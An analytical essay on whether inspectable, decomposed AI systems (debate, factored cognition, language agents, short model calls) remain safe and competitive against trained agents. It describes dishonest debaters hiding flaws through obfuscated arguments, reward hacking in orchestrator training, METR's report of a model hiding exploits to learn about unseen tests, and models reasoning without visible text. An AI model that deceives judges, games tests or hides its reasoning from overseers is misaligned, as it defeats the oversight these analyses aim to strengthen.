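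A separate verifier is the obvious safeguard, but it helps only if it checks the right information. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure happened, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Under a standard labelling scheme, the fault in 44 of the runs was incorrect verification, but the underlying errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabricated facts, and 12 cases of garbled handovers, misread observations and faulty instructions. A verifier that sees only the worker's finished step can't catch a fabricated fact, which requires checking where the claim came from, or a faulty instruction, which requires comparing the task with the user's original request.

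This is somewhat encouraging for keeping a readable record, since the evidence was usually there. But the safety argument depends on someone or something using that evidence.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The errors discussed so far were accidental. An AI system may produce errors that are much harder to locate if it is trying to get a false conclusion accepted, or if its training rewards it for winning arguments.

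Alignment researchers encountered this problem while testing *debate*, a scheme in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a human judge decides between them. In the structured version, a debater supports an answer with several smaller claims. The opponent objects to one of them, the next round is about that claim alone, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge therefore follows a single path through a tree of claims that may be far too big to read in full. This is safe if the honest debater can always direct the dispute to the flaw.

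That condition failed when people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. At least one of these must be false, but a debater who could reliably say which, for any X, could use that ability to factor the number.

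In a second example, from formal logic, the flaw becomes harder to find with every split. Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater wants to defend it.

1. Choose a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. Claim "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false.
2. Choose another such statement B, and support "A" with two further claims: "B implies A", and "if B implies A, then A".
3. Do the same for "A implies F" with a third statement, C.

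There are now four claims at the bottom of the tree, and whatever the truth about A, B and C, exactly one of the four is false. Each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of picking the false one.

The honest debater can reply to a long, flawed argument only by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the two situations look nearly identical to the judge. In the physics debates, honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had already reached about 30 claims when less than half of the tree was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom to side with the honest debater.

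Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument if it is small enough that somebody could find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They thought that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. For example, a physicist's experience with hundreds of problems may give them good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, even if they can't turn that reason into steps that a layperson can check.

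Readers suggested letting the honest debater open a new debate about whether the argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious thing to try, but worried that the reasons for suspicion would often be intuitive, which a debate can't settle. Another suggestion was to make both sides write out their entire argument in advance. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was supposed to handle longer ones. The evidence is also incomplete, because Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically shown the bad arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws.

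Iterated amplification has the same problem as debate when a split includes subquestions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, someone looking at the top can't tell a bad split with a wrong answer from a good split with a right one. HCH has the same weakness if any of its workers can be fooled by a plausible split.

The debate experiments also revealed a simpler problem, in which every claim was correct but the overall impression was misleading. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by letting the debaters argue about whether the claims supported the answer. Similarly, steps that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful task, so someone also has to judge the task as a whole.

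### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. If the prover thinks a probability is wrong, the debate moves to that claim. Both sides collect rewards in every round.

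Suppose the prover presents 20 claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can work out which. The estimator can give each claim a 95% probability of being true. Each estimate looks reasonable, but the 5% doubts add up to 100%, so the claims together provide no assurance that the conclusion is true. The estimates reflect all the information the estimator has, without requiring it to identify the false claim.

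To beat these estimates, the prover would have to show that some claim should have a noticeably different probability. The mathematical proof relies on *computational indistinguishability*, an idea from cryptography in which two things count as equivalent if no efficient procedure can tell them apart. If the prover can't find the flaw either, it has no efficient way to show that the estimates are wrong. It might try to hide the flaw again one level further down. In the idealised case analysed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, with q claims per split, this leaves the estimator's probability off by at most 1/q².

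The same rules must also accept sound arguments, or the estimator could win by doubting everything. This guarantee depends on an assumption of *stability*. Roughly, the honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its claims shift very slightly. A proof with a thousand indispensable steps can fail this test even if every step is correct, because a doubt of 0.1% about each is enough to undermine the conclusion. This assumption is close to the robustness condition that Barnes and Christiano reached five years earlier.

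The new rules therefore do more to stop a dishonest prover than to help an honest one whose only argument is long and fragile. They also assume two debaters with comparable computing power, training that brings both close to their best strategies, and a human judge who is right about the smallest claims. The disagreements in Ought's film-review study are a reason to doubt that last assumption. The theorem can't establish how many real questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates suggest that rather few expert judgements built on long experience may have them.

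## Why trained agents overtook hand-built scaffolds

Voting, verifiers and debate can make a compositional system more reliable, but developers will build one only if it is competitive with the alternatives. In 2022, Ought was already unsure whether compositional systems would stay competitive.

### Ought's two attractors

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought described process-based and outcome-based design as two *attractors*, states that a technology drifts into and then has trouble leaving. Developers can drift towards outcome-based design without deciding to give up on inspection, because each time they train a system's parts to improve one overall score, the parts' labels describe what they do a little less accurately.

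Ought thought that process-based design could be an attractor too, if an advanced system rejected changes that would spoil its structure. Suppose one component suggests new weights that would improve the results but make another component harder to interpret. A third component would evaluate the proposal and reject it, because every component must keep a role that makes sense without reference to the overall goal. Ought admitted that this attractor looked much weaker. It protects only one system at a time, and it needs a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

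The commenter who doubted that anyone would keep such a rule under commercial pressure suggested that reuse might protect modular systems better. A robot arm can run on one network that turns camera images directly into movements, or on a general vision network connected to a general action network through a shared description of objects. The second design may be much cheaper because the developer can spread the cost of training the general networks over many products. This works only while training costs more than running the system.

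Another commenter doubted that people knew the right processes to prescribe. The commenter wrote that we ultimately want models to determine their own way of doing things, and that a fixed procedure could limit them.

Both comments hold up fairly well. Developers do reuse a few general models in thousands of products, but those models are general agents that decide how to work, and the readable interface the first commenter had in mind has mostly gone.

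### o1-ioi against o3

The best-documented comparison is in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It had the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. The model was o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming, and OpenAI's engineers wrote a scaffold for it:

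1. *Split.* They made a separate document for each subtask of a problem, following the official scoring guide, and removed everything about the other subtasks.
2. *Sample.* The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. *Generate tests.* The model also wrote programs that produce random test inputs, and others that check whether an input is valid. The scaffold kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
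4. *Group.* Programs that gave identical outputs on all of these inputs went into the same cluster.
5. *Rank.* The scaffold scored the programs with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned the weights on earlier years' contests.
6. *Submit.* It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down.

o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen programs would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy was worth nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection at all, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The model had therefore written many good programs that the scaffold failed to pick out.

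OpenAI later gave the same six problems to an early version of o3, its next reasoning model, and kept the limit of 50 submissions. The model made 1,024 attempts at each full problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. This time nobody split the problems or clustered the answers, and the model scored 396 points.

On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates the competitors, OpenAI also measured the intermediate stages.

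| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi's model without the scaffold | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full hand-written strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 without a hand-written strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

The scaffold added 407 points to the score of the model it was written for, three times as much as the extra training that had turned o1 into o1-ioi's model. A single simple filter accounted for 285 of those points. But o3 then beat the whole system by 510 points.

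o3 overtook o1-ioi partly because it had learned to do some of the work of o1-ioi's scaffold. When its solution to a problem was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. OpenAI's engineers had built a similar check into o1-ioi by hand, but o3 learned it through reinforcement learning.

The comparison is uneven because o3 had more training than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 tested on the IOI was later than the one tested on Codeforces and had seen more recent data. The results show that a better-trained model beat an older one with a scaffold, but not how much the same scaffold would have helped o3. o1-ioi is also an imperfect stand-in for the alignment programmes, since its model came from outcome-based training and no one was expected to read the 10,000 programs it generated. Its engineers could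 choose any structure that raised the score. They would have had fewer options if the scaffold also had to be easy for people to inspect, so it would probably have done worse.

### Coding agents with very little around them

Software engineering went through a similar change. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. To solve one, a system has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI's o1-preview had no training in running code or editing files, so OpenAI tested it with Agentless, the best open-source scaffold available when it set up the test. Agentless, released in 2024, has the model work through three stages in a fixed order, rather than decide for itself what to do next. The stages are finding the code that needs changing, drafting several patches, and choosing one.

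In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% with mini-SWE-agent, an agent whose core is about 100 lines of Python. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines. The agent runs a simple loop in which the model writes a command, the software executes it, and the output goes back to the model. The model decides which files to open, what to test and when to stop. The mini-swe-agent project later reported 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 82%, in 22nd place.

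These percentages need some caution. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Vals AI has archived the benchmark. Scores can also change when a tester changes the scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results, notes a significant upgrade to Epoch's scaffold in February 2026. The SWE-bench team made mini-SWE-agent the default for its leaderboard to compare models on equal terms, so the default ranking can't show whether a more elaborate scaffold would do better.

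A newer benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. According to Harbor, a site that hosts it, all its leaderboard scores also come from mini-SWE-agent. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a pilot in which models did as well or better in their makers' own coding products, though the size of that advantage isn't settled. Developers were still using both kinds of harness in late October 2026. LLM Reference lists a self-reported DeepSWE result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon using mini-SWE-agent, and another result, from a Moonshot launch table, using Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

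*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports a controlled test in machine-learning engineering that kept the model fixed and changed only what surrounded it. The tasks came from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and the test measured how often an agent's result would have won a medal. Every system ran on the same hardware.

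The researchers added the usual components one at a time. By far the largest improvement, in a test with a six-hour limit, came from letting the model run commands and edit files instead of writing a complete program in a chat window. In later comparisons, which allowed 24 hours, they first tried four scripted rules for which earlier solution to build on, such as always taking the best one so far or starting afresh each time. No rule was significantly better than another. Then they removed the rules and let the model work in one long session, with a short prompt to carry on whenever it stopped. This version, called Malena, won medals significantly more often than any of the scripted searches.

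Adding more agents to Malena didn't help either. The results below are for the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 14 tasks.

| Set-up | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% |
| One session, encouraged to delegate to subagents | 45.2% |
| Three sessions in parallel | 52.4% |
| Three sessions in parallel that can message each other | 33.3% |

On a larger set of 30 tasks, Malena with GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published harness. No published harness was significantly better than Malena with any model tested. One of them, MLEvolve, did better on average with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This fits the o1-ioi result, since a hand-written procedure helps most when the model can't yet work out a good one itself.

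Brilliantov and colleagues also found that the agent, left to organise its own work, usually built one complete pipeline and spent the rest of the day modifying it, reusing its own code for loading data and checking results. It worked on every stage of the pipeline early on and concentrated on improving its score towards the end. Published harnesses are designed to impose roughly this pattern on an agent.

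Some of Brilliantov and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, and they may have tuned their own system more carefully than the others. But they also cite Sghaier and colleagues, who studied 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses and found no significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same. That finding and the o1-ioi comparison are together strong evidence against the fourth premise, at least for tasks that a computer can grade.

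Ought cared most about tasks that nobody can grade in a reasonable time, such as forecasts over decades and policy questions. These tasks provide much less feedback for reinforcement learning on results, and none of these experiments covers them. An inspectable system might still be competitive on such tasks, but a developer with a strong general agent will probably use that agent for them too.

### Training a model to delegate

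Trained agents still split problems into parts. In the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot describes how it used reinforcement learning to teach a model to do the splitting. The system has an *orchestrator*, which divides up a task, and *subagents*, which each receive one piece. A training run goes like this:

1. The orchestrator receives a task that is too long for one agent to finish within its limits, for example a search through many independent sources. The prompt doesn't tell it to delegate.
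2. At each stage it either uses a tool itself or creates a group of subagents and gives each one a subtask.
3. The subagents work at the same time and send back their results. They are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model.
4. Training adjusts the orchestrator to get more reward, and leaves the subagents alone.

The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the whole task. With this term alone, the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything itself, so the Kimi Team added r_parallel, which rewards creating subagents. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by creating many subagents with no sensible division of work. To prevent this reward hacking, r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Both extra rewards shrink to zero over the course of training, leaving only r_perf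 by the end.

The system also has a limited number of *critical steps*. For every stage, the Kimi Team counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + largest number of steps by any one subagent)

The forty papers on iron take three steps each, so a single agent needs 120 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step giving ten papers to each of four subagents, the total is 1 + 30 = 31. If it instead gives 37 papers to one subagent and one to each of the others, the total is 1 + 111 = 112, and the extra subagents hardly help. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to split the work evenly.

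On wide searches, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct items it finds with the share of its results that are correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial developer that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. But running more subagents doesn't guarantee a better division of the work. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time by working in parallel than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

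Some subagents can fail even when the final answer is right, or succeed when it is wrong, so the Kimi Team found it hard to say which parts deserved the reward. Freezing the subagents avoided this problem. It also kept them from drifting into new roles while the orchestrator learned, which is relevant to Ought's argument about drift. However, Moonshot froze them to keep training stable, and they were already products of earlier training.

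The orchestrator, however, learned from results how to split up a task. A reviewer with access to the logs could read the assignments in a run, which can last up to 1,500 steps. But people could endorse a recipe in Ought's scheme before the system used it, whereas the orchestrator makes up a new division of labour for each task, and a reviewer has to judge each one.

### Models that call themselves

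A *recursive language model* leaves more of the split on the record, because the model writes it down as a program. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, designed the method for inputs that are too long for a model to read at once:

1. The scaffold stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only its length, a short extract from the beginning, and instructions for reading the rest.
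2. The model writes code that searches the text or cuts it into pieces. The code can call the model again on any piece, including inside a loop.
3. The scaffold runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The model sees only the beginning of anything the code prints.
4. The model writes more code, until it stores an answer in a variable called "Final".

The variable does the same job as the pointers in Ought's question trees. The loop also matters because a few lines of code can send the same question to thousands of pieces, while a model that has to write out each subquestion separately will manage only a handful.

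Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, using the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls on individual pieces. They also ran a version that had the Python session but couldn't call a model on the pieces.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Python session, no further calls | Python session with calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
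| Labelling and counting nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, some or all inputs were too long for GPT-5 alone, and nearly all the improvement came from storing the text outside the model. Splitting the work among further model calls mattered more when the answer depended on almost every line, but it could also make results worse. The open model Qwen3-Coder answered questions about code better without these calls. On average, it also did worse when the calls could make calls of their own, because it often wrote faulty code and each level added more faults.

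Another experiment tested how well the model divided problems. The problems, from a benchmark called LongCoT-mini, consist of many subproblems that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6%. In mathematics, its score fell from 26.0% alone to 5.6% as a recursive model, but rose to 32.0% with the hints. People who understood the problems could evidently still divide them better than the model did.

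They also showed that a model can learn to do this better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 successful runs by a much larger one, on tasks unrelated to the tests, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%. The training concentrated on how to divide the work, since answering one piece is much like ordinary reasoning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models trained with a stricter form of isolation. The model opens a separate context for a subproblem, works there without access to anything else, and returns only the answer. This is close to Ought's workspaces, except that the model decides when to open one.

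It is easier to check how a recursive model divides a task than how an orchestrator does, because a program of a few lines may describe thousands of calls. A reader could see, for instance, that the code selects papers by searching for "randomised" and would miss any that spell it with a "z". But the model writes the program during the run, so someone has to read it in time to stop a bad one, and the program doesn't show whether the individual answers are right. Zhang and colleagues say researchers have hardly explored how to build guardrails for such systems.

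### What a scaffold can still change

After o1 came out, the alignment researcher Seth Herd distinguished between training a model's chain of thought and training the outer loop that organises a long task. He expected developers to do the first but wasn't sure that the second would help. He argued that a script based roughly on how people tackle complex tasks need not interfere with the model's trained reasoning, so he expected scripted outer loops to keep a role, though he didn't know how big. So far that role looks fairly small for the strongest models. Moonshot has trained an outer loop, and the scripted searches in Brilliantov and colleagues' study did worse than prompting the model to keep going.

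Hand-built loops have lasted better in competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest in abstract puzzles, names the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of that year. Such a loop tries a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback and revises it repeatedly. Some entrants built these loops around commercial models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another special model and test-time procedure built for the IOI, two years after o1-ioi. In these cases a team wants the best score on one kind of problem and has a reliable signal to improve against. The loops mostly return to the same whole problem, so they don't give an inspector the small, separate questions that factored cognition promised.

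The largest recent effect of a harness was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the visible notes that the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

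| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, compared this with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Standard harness.

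OpenAI had found a similar gap in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each time, although in training it had always kept its earlier reasoning.

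So a harness can still make an enormous difference to a strong model, but the Adapter does this by restoring the conditions the model trained in, without dividing the game into parts or prescribing any steps. Compositional systems rely on isolated calls that pass on only a little readable text, so they would take away at least as much of the model's working memory as the Standard harness does. In another test, where Astra could run code, it wrote much of its own scaffold. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' patrols.

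The Adapter also makes the system harder to inspect, since ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves. Nobody has published how much of Astra's gain came from that hidden reasoning and how much from the condensed history. If most came from the reasoning, a developer who insisted on readable notes would have to accept a large drop in performance.

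## Keeping each model call short and narrow

Backers of compositional systems wanted a model to start each call with no reasoning carried over from earlier ones, think briefly and answer one small question. They thought this would give it little chance to do anything dangerous, even if its training had gone wrong. Discarding earlier reasoning can hurt performance, however, and GPT-6 Astra lost many points on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its private reasoning between moves.

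### Three limits

"Short and narrow" covers three separate limits, and a developer can loosen one while keeping the others.

| Limit | What it restricts | Failure it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text a call receives | Building up hidden knowledge from step to step |
| Computation | The work a network does before it writes something readable | Long-range planning that nobody can see |
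| Scope | The share of the task a call is responsible for | Pursuing a goal across many steps |

One call in the iron example decides whether a paper describes a randomised trial. Suppose the model has acquired a preference for selling supplements. Because of the context limit, it has no access to the other calls' decisions, so it can't tell whether this paper will make any difference. The computation limit allows very little computation between reading the paper and writing yes or no, probably too little to devise an elaborate plan. Under the scope limit, its answer keeps or drops one paper, and it gets no later turn to exploit the result.

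The model could still do damage with a much simpler policy, such as giving a failing verdict to every trial with disappointing results. All forty design checks run on the same weights, so they could apply this policy without remembering anything or exchanging messages. Short calls therefore protect better against schemes that need planning than against a bias that works one paper at a time. An inspector would have to compare the verdicts on many trials to find such a bias.

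Ought argued that limiting a model's context, computation and "neural memory" lowers the risk of *inner misalignment*, in which training leaves a model with a goal other than the one its developers intended. It thought the risk was highest where a model can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow, and not just a few facts. Ought saw decomposition as a complement to research on reading a network's internals, because good decomposition leaves researchers less to explain.

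The context limit supports only part of the claim that short, narrow calls lower risk. A call that receives one paragraph still runs a network that may have been trained on much of the internet, so it can draw on extensive information about the world even when it has little about the task. Part of Ought's answer was to use smaller models for individual parts. In a discussion with readers, Ought said it didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training altogether, but thought even a small reduction would help.

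### The 2023 case for language agents

In early 2023 programmers started putting GPT-4 in simple loops. In AutoGPT, one of the best known, the user typed in a goal and a script prompted the model for subgoals. The model proposed an action for the current subgoal, such as a web search, and another call checked whether the subgoal was complete. If it wasn't, the script tried again. Since the model retained nothing between calls, the script saved results in text files and pasted the relevant ones into later calls.

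Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, argued in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) that systems like this would be unusually easy to align. Users state the goal in plain language, and the script can repeat it to the model as often as necessary. Much of the planning happens in English between calls, where a person or another model can check it. To do harm, the model would have to deceive a system it is part of. Herd also expected people to build these agents anyway because they were useful, so making them safe might take little extra effort.

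He listed several problems himself. Trains of thought would go off topic, transcripts would soon be too long for anyone to read, and an agent's interpretation of its goals might drift as it learned. He also acknowledged that further development of the models might overtake the whole approach, and something close to that happened.

A commenter later raised a dilemma with Herd about adding scripted checks for biased reasoning. Suppose developers train the whole system. If a check lowers the system's score, training will work against the check, and if it raises the score, the model should learn to do something similar without the script. Herd expected the cost of long tasks to limit such training, but Moonshot has since trained an orchestrator on long tasks.

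The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most detailed case in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They used "language agent" to mean a language model plus files that list the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town. One resident, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election, and by the evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

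They argued that language agents ease three alignment problems:

- **Rewards that miss the point.** Researchers once rewarded an agent for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can simply receive the instruction to put the red brick on the blue one.
- **Goals that generalise badly.** Another agent trained with many chests and few keys. When keys became plentiful, it collected them for their own sake. A language agent would understand that keys are only useful for opening chests.
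- **Unreadable decisions.** People can open the agent's files and read its goal and its plan.

The obvious worry is that the model inside the agent has its own goals and slips them into the plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave three reasons why this would be difficult:

1. Nobody tells the model that its outputs steer an agent, or how the agent's software works. It has no reason to mislead, and no way of knowing which answers would have which effect.
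2. The weights don't change while the agent runs, so the model can't store a plan there.
3. It would have to store the plan in the agent's memory files, where people can read it.

To show how much this might matter, they started from researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe through loss of control. They then tried two ways of putting numbers on "very substantially" and "moderately" lower.

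| Step in the argument | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Small reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| People fail to stop them | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

One version lowers the risk 200-fold and the other about fivefold, so the final number depends mostly on the choice of conversion. The reductions also include a guess about how widely developers would use language agents, so they're best read as illustrations.

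A commenter asked how well an agent could plan if its beliefs and desires existed only as text, since a person also draws on everything stored in the brain. They also asked what would happen once the world had changed so much that the model lacked the concepts to reason about it, as waiting for people to invent those concepts and write about them seemed too slow. The commenter added that Christiano had worried about attacks on the model inside iterated amplification, and had proposed resource-intensive defences that the language-agent proposals didn't discuss.

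Yum objected in 2024 that agents that reliably do what they're told would also be more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original argument was only about humans losing control of AI. That seems fair, but it means the numbers above leave out deliberate misuse.

The three reasons given for why the inner model can't scheme are now less convincing than the rest of the argument. They assume a model that learned to predict text and has no information that a script is using it as an agent. An agent trained on whole tasks with tools gets plenty of information about that role from its training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did foresee that if language agents performed worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning, developers would have an incentive to invest in the latter. They suggested confining reinforcement learning to modules for narrow tasks.

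Natural-language instructions haven't prevented reward hacking either. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard harness. It counted as cheating both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallowed. The model sometimes hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR noted that the wording of the harness's prompts can also affect how often models cheat.

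An intermediate submission is useful for spying only if the agent gets another turn. The case is therefore a fairly good argument for the scope limit, but it gives little reason to rely on a clearly written goal.

### Longer contexts and longer runs

The context limit began as a technical necessity. Wu and colleagues had to cut up novels because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 in two versions, with context windows of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 with a window of up to a million tokens, nearly 500 times GPT-3's. That window could hold an average book from the summarisation experiment several times over.

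A model doesn't necessarily use all of its context window well. Herd noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 seemed to do better with a short, relevant prompt than with a full window, and argued that pasting in only relevant memories would prevent interference. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5 still had this problem two years later.

Runs have also grown longer, from Ought's 15-minute workspaces to as many as 1,500 steps for Moonshot's orchestrator and 24 hours for Brilliantov and colleagues' agent in 2026. An agent that uses a tool 1,500 times still makes many separate calls, but each call usually receives a record of the earlier ones, so the calls are no longer isolated from each other much.

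Even agents made of short calls could accumulate abilities. *Scaffolded LLMs* gives the example of Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft and wrote small scripts for itself to reuse. People could at least read Voyager's scripts and AutoGPT's text files, unlike the private reasoning that Astra keeps between moves.

### Thinking without writing

A language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps a calculation can have within one pass. If the calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, and a person can inspect that result.

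Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a measure called *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations that never passes through something a person can interpret. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) proposes a specific way to calculate it, so that AI companies could report how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

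Suppose a network has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If people can interpret those tokens, the longest chain of opaque computation is roughly 100 layers, however many tokens the model writes. If the network instead passes its internal numbers directly from one reasoning step to the next, the chain can reach 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 layers. That makes the computation limit a thousand times looser, though an outsider would see the same question and answer.

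A model's depth only limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, so researchers also test what models do within that limit. In late 2025 the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt had models answer 907 mathematics problems, mostly easy ones from school competitions, without writing out any working. In some runs he added filler text before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, or repeated the question several times.

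| Condition | Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45% |
| Immediate answer after counting to 300 | 51% |
| Immediate answer after repeats of the question | 51% |
| Up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning | 91% |

The numbers from 1 to 300 contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, without adding layers. A reader suggested that the text might just be a hint that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt tried other descriptions of the filler, and the wording made almost no difference.

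Earlier research had found that models from before 2024 couldn't use filler like this without special training. The first model to improve measurably in Greenblatt's tests was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, so the ability had existed for well over a year before he measured it. He estimated that repeating the question let a model handle problems that take people about 1.3 times as long. With five repeats, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a good secondary-school competitor three to four minutes. These times are the model's own estimates. The problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and filler may not improve anything else.

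A call that writes only yes or no can do more hidden work than the programmes' backers would have seen in the models of 2022, though far less than developing a new branch of science would take. The jump from 51% to 91% suggests that even a strong model needs to write things down for much of what it can do, which strengthens the case for the computation limit as long as the writing can be trusted.

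A model may settle part of its answer before it writes out its reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites several studies in which the first stages of a chain of thought were enough to predict the final answer. It suggests that on simple tasks, a model's early internal states may already contain a rough version of the answer.

### How much of a task a model can take on

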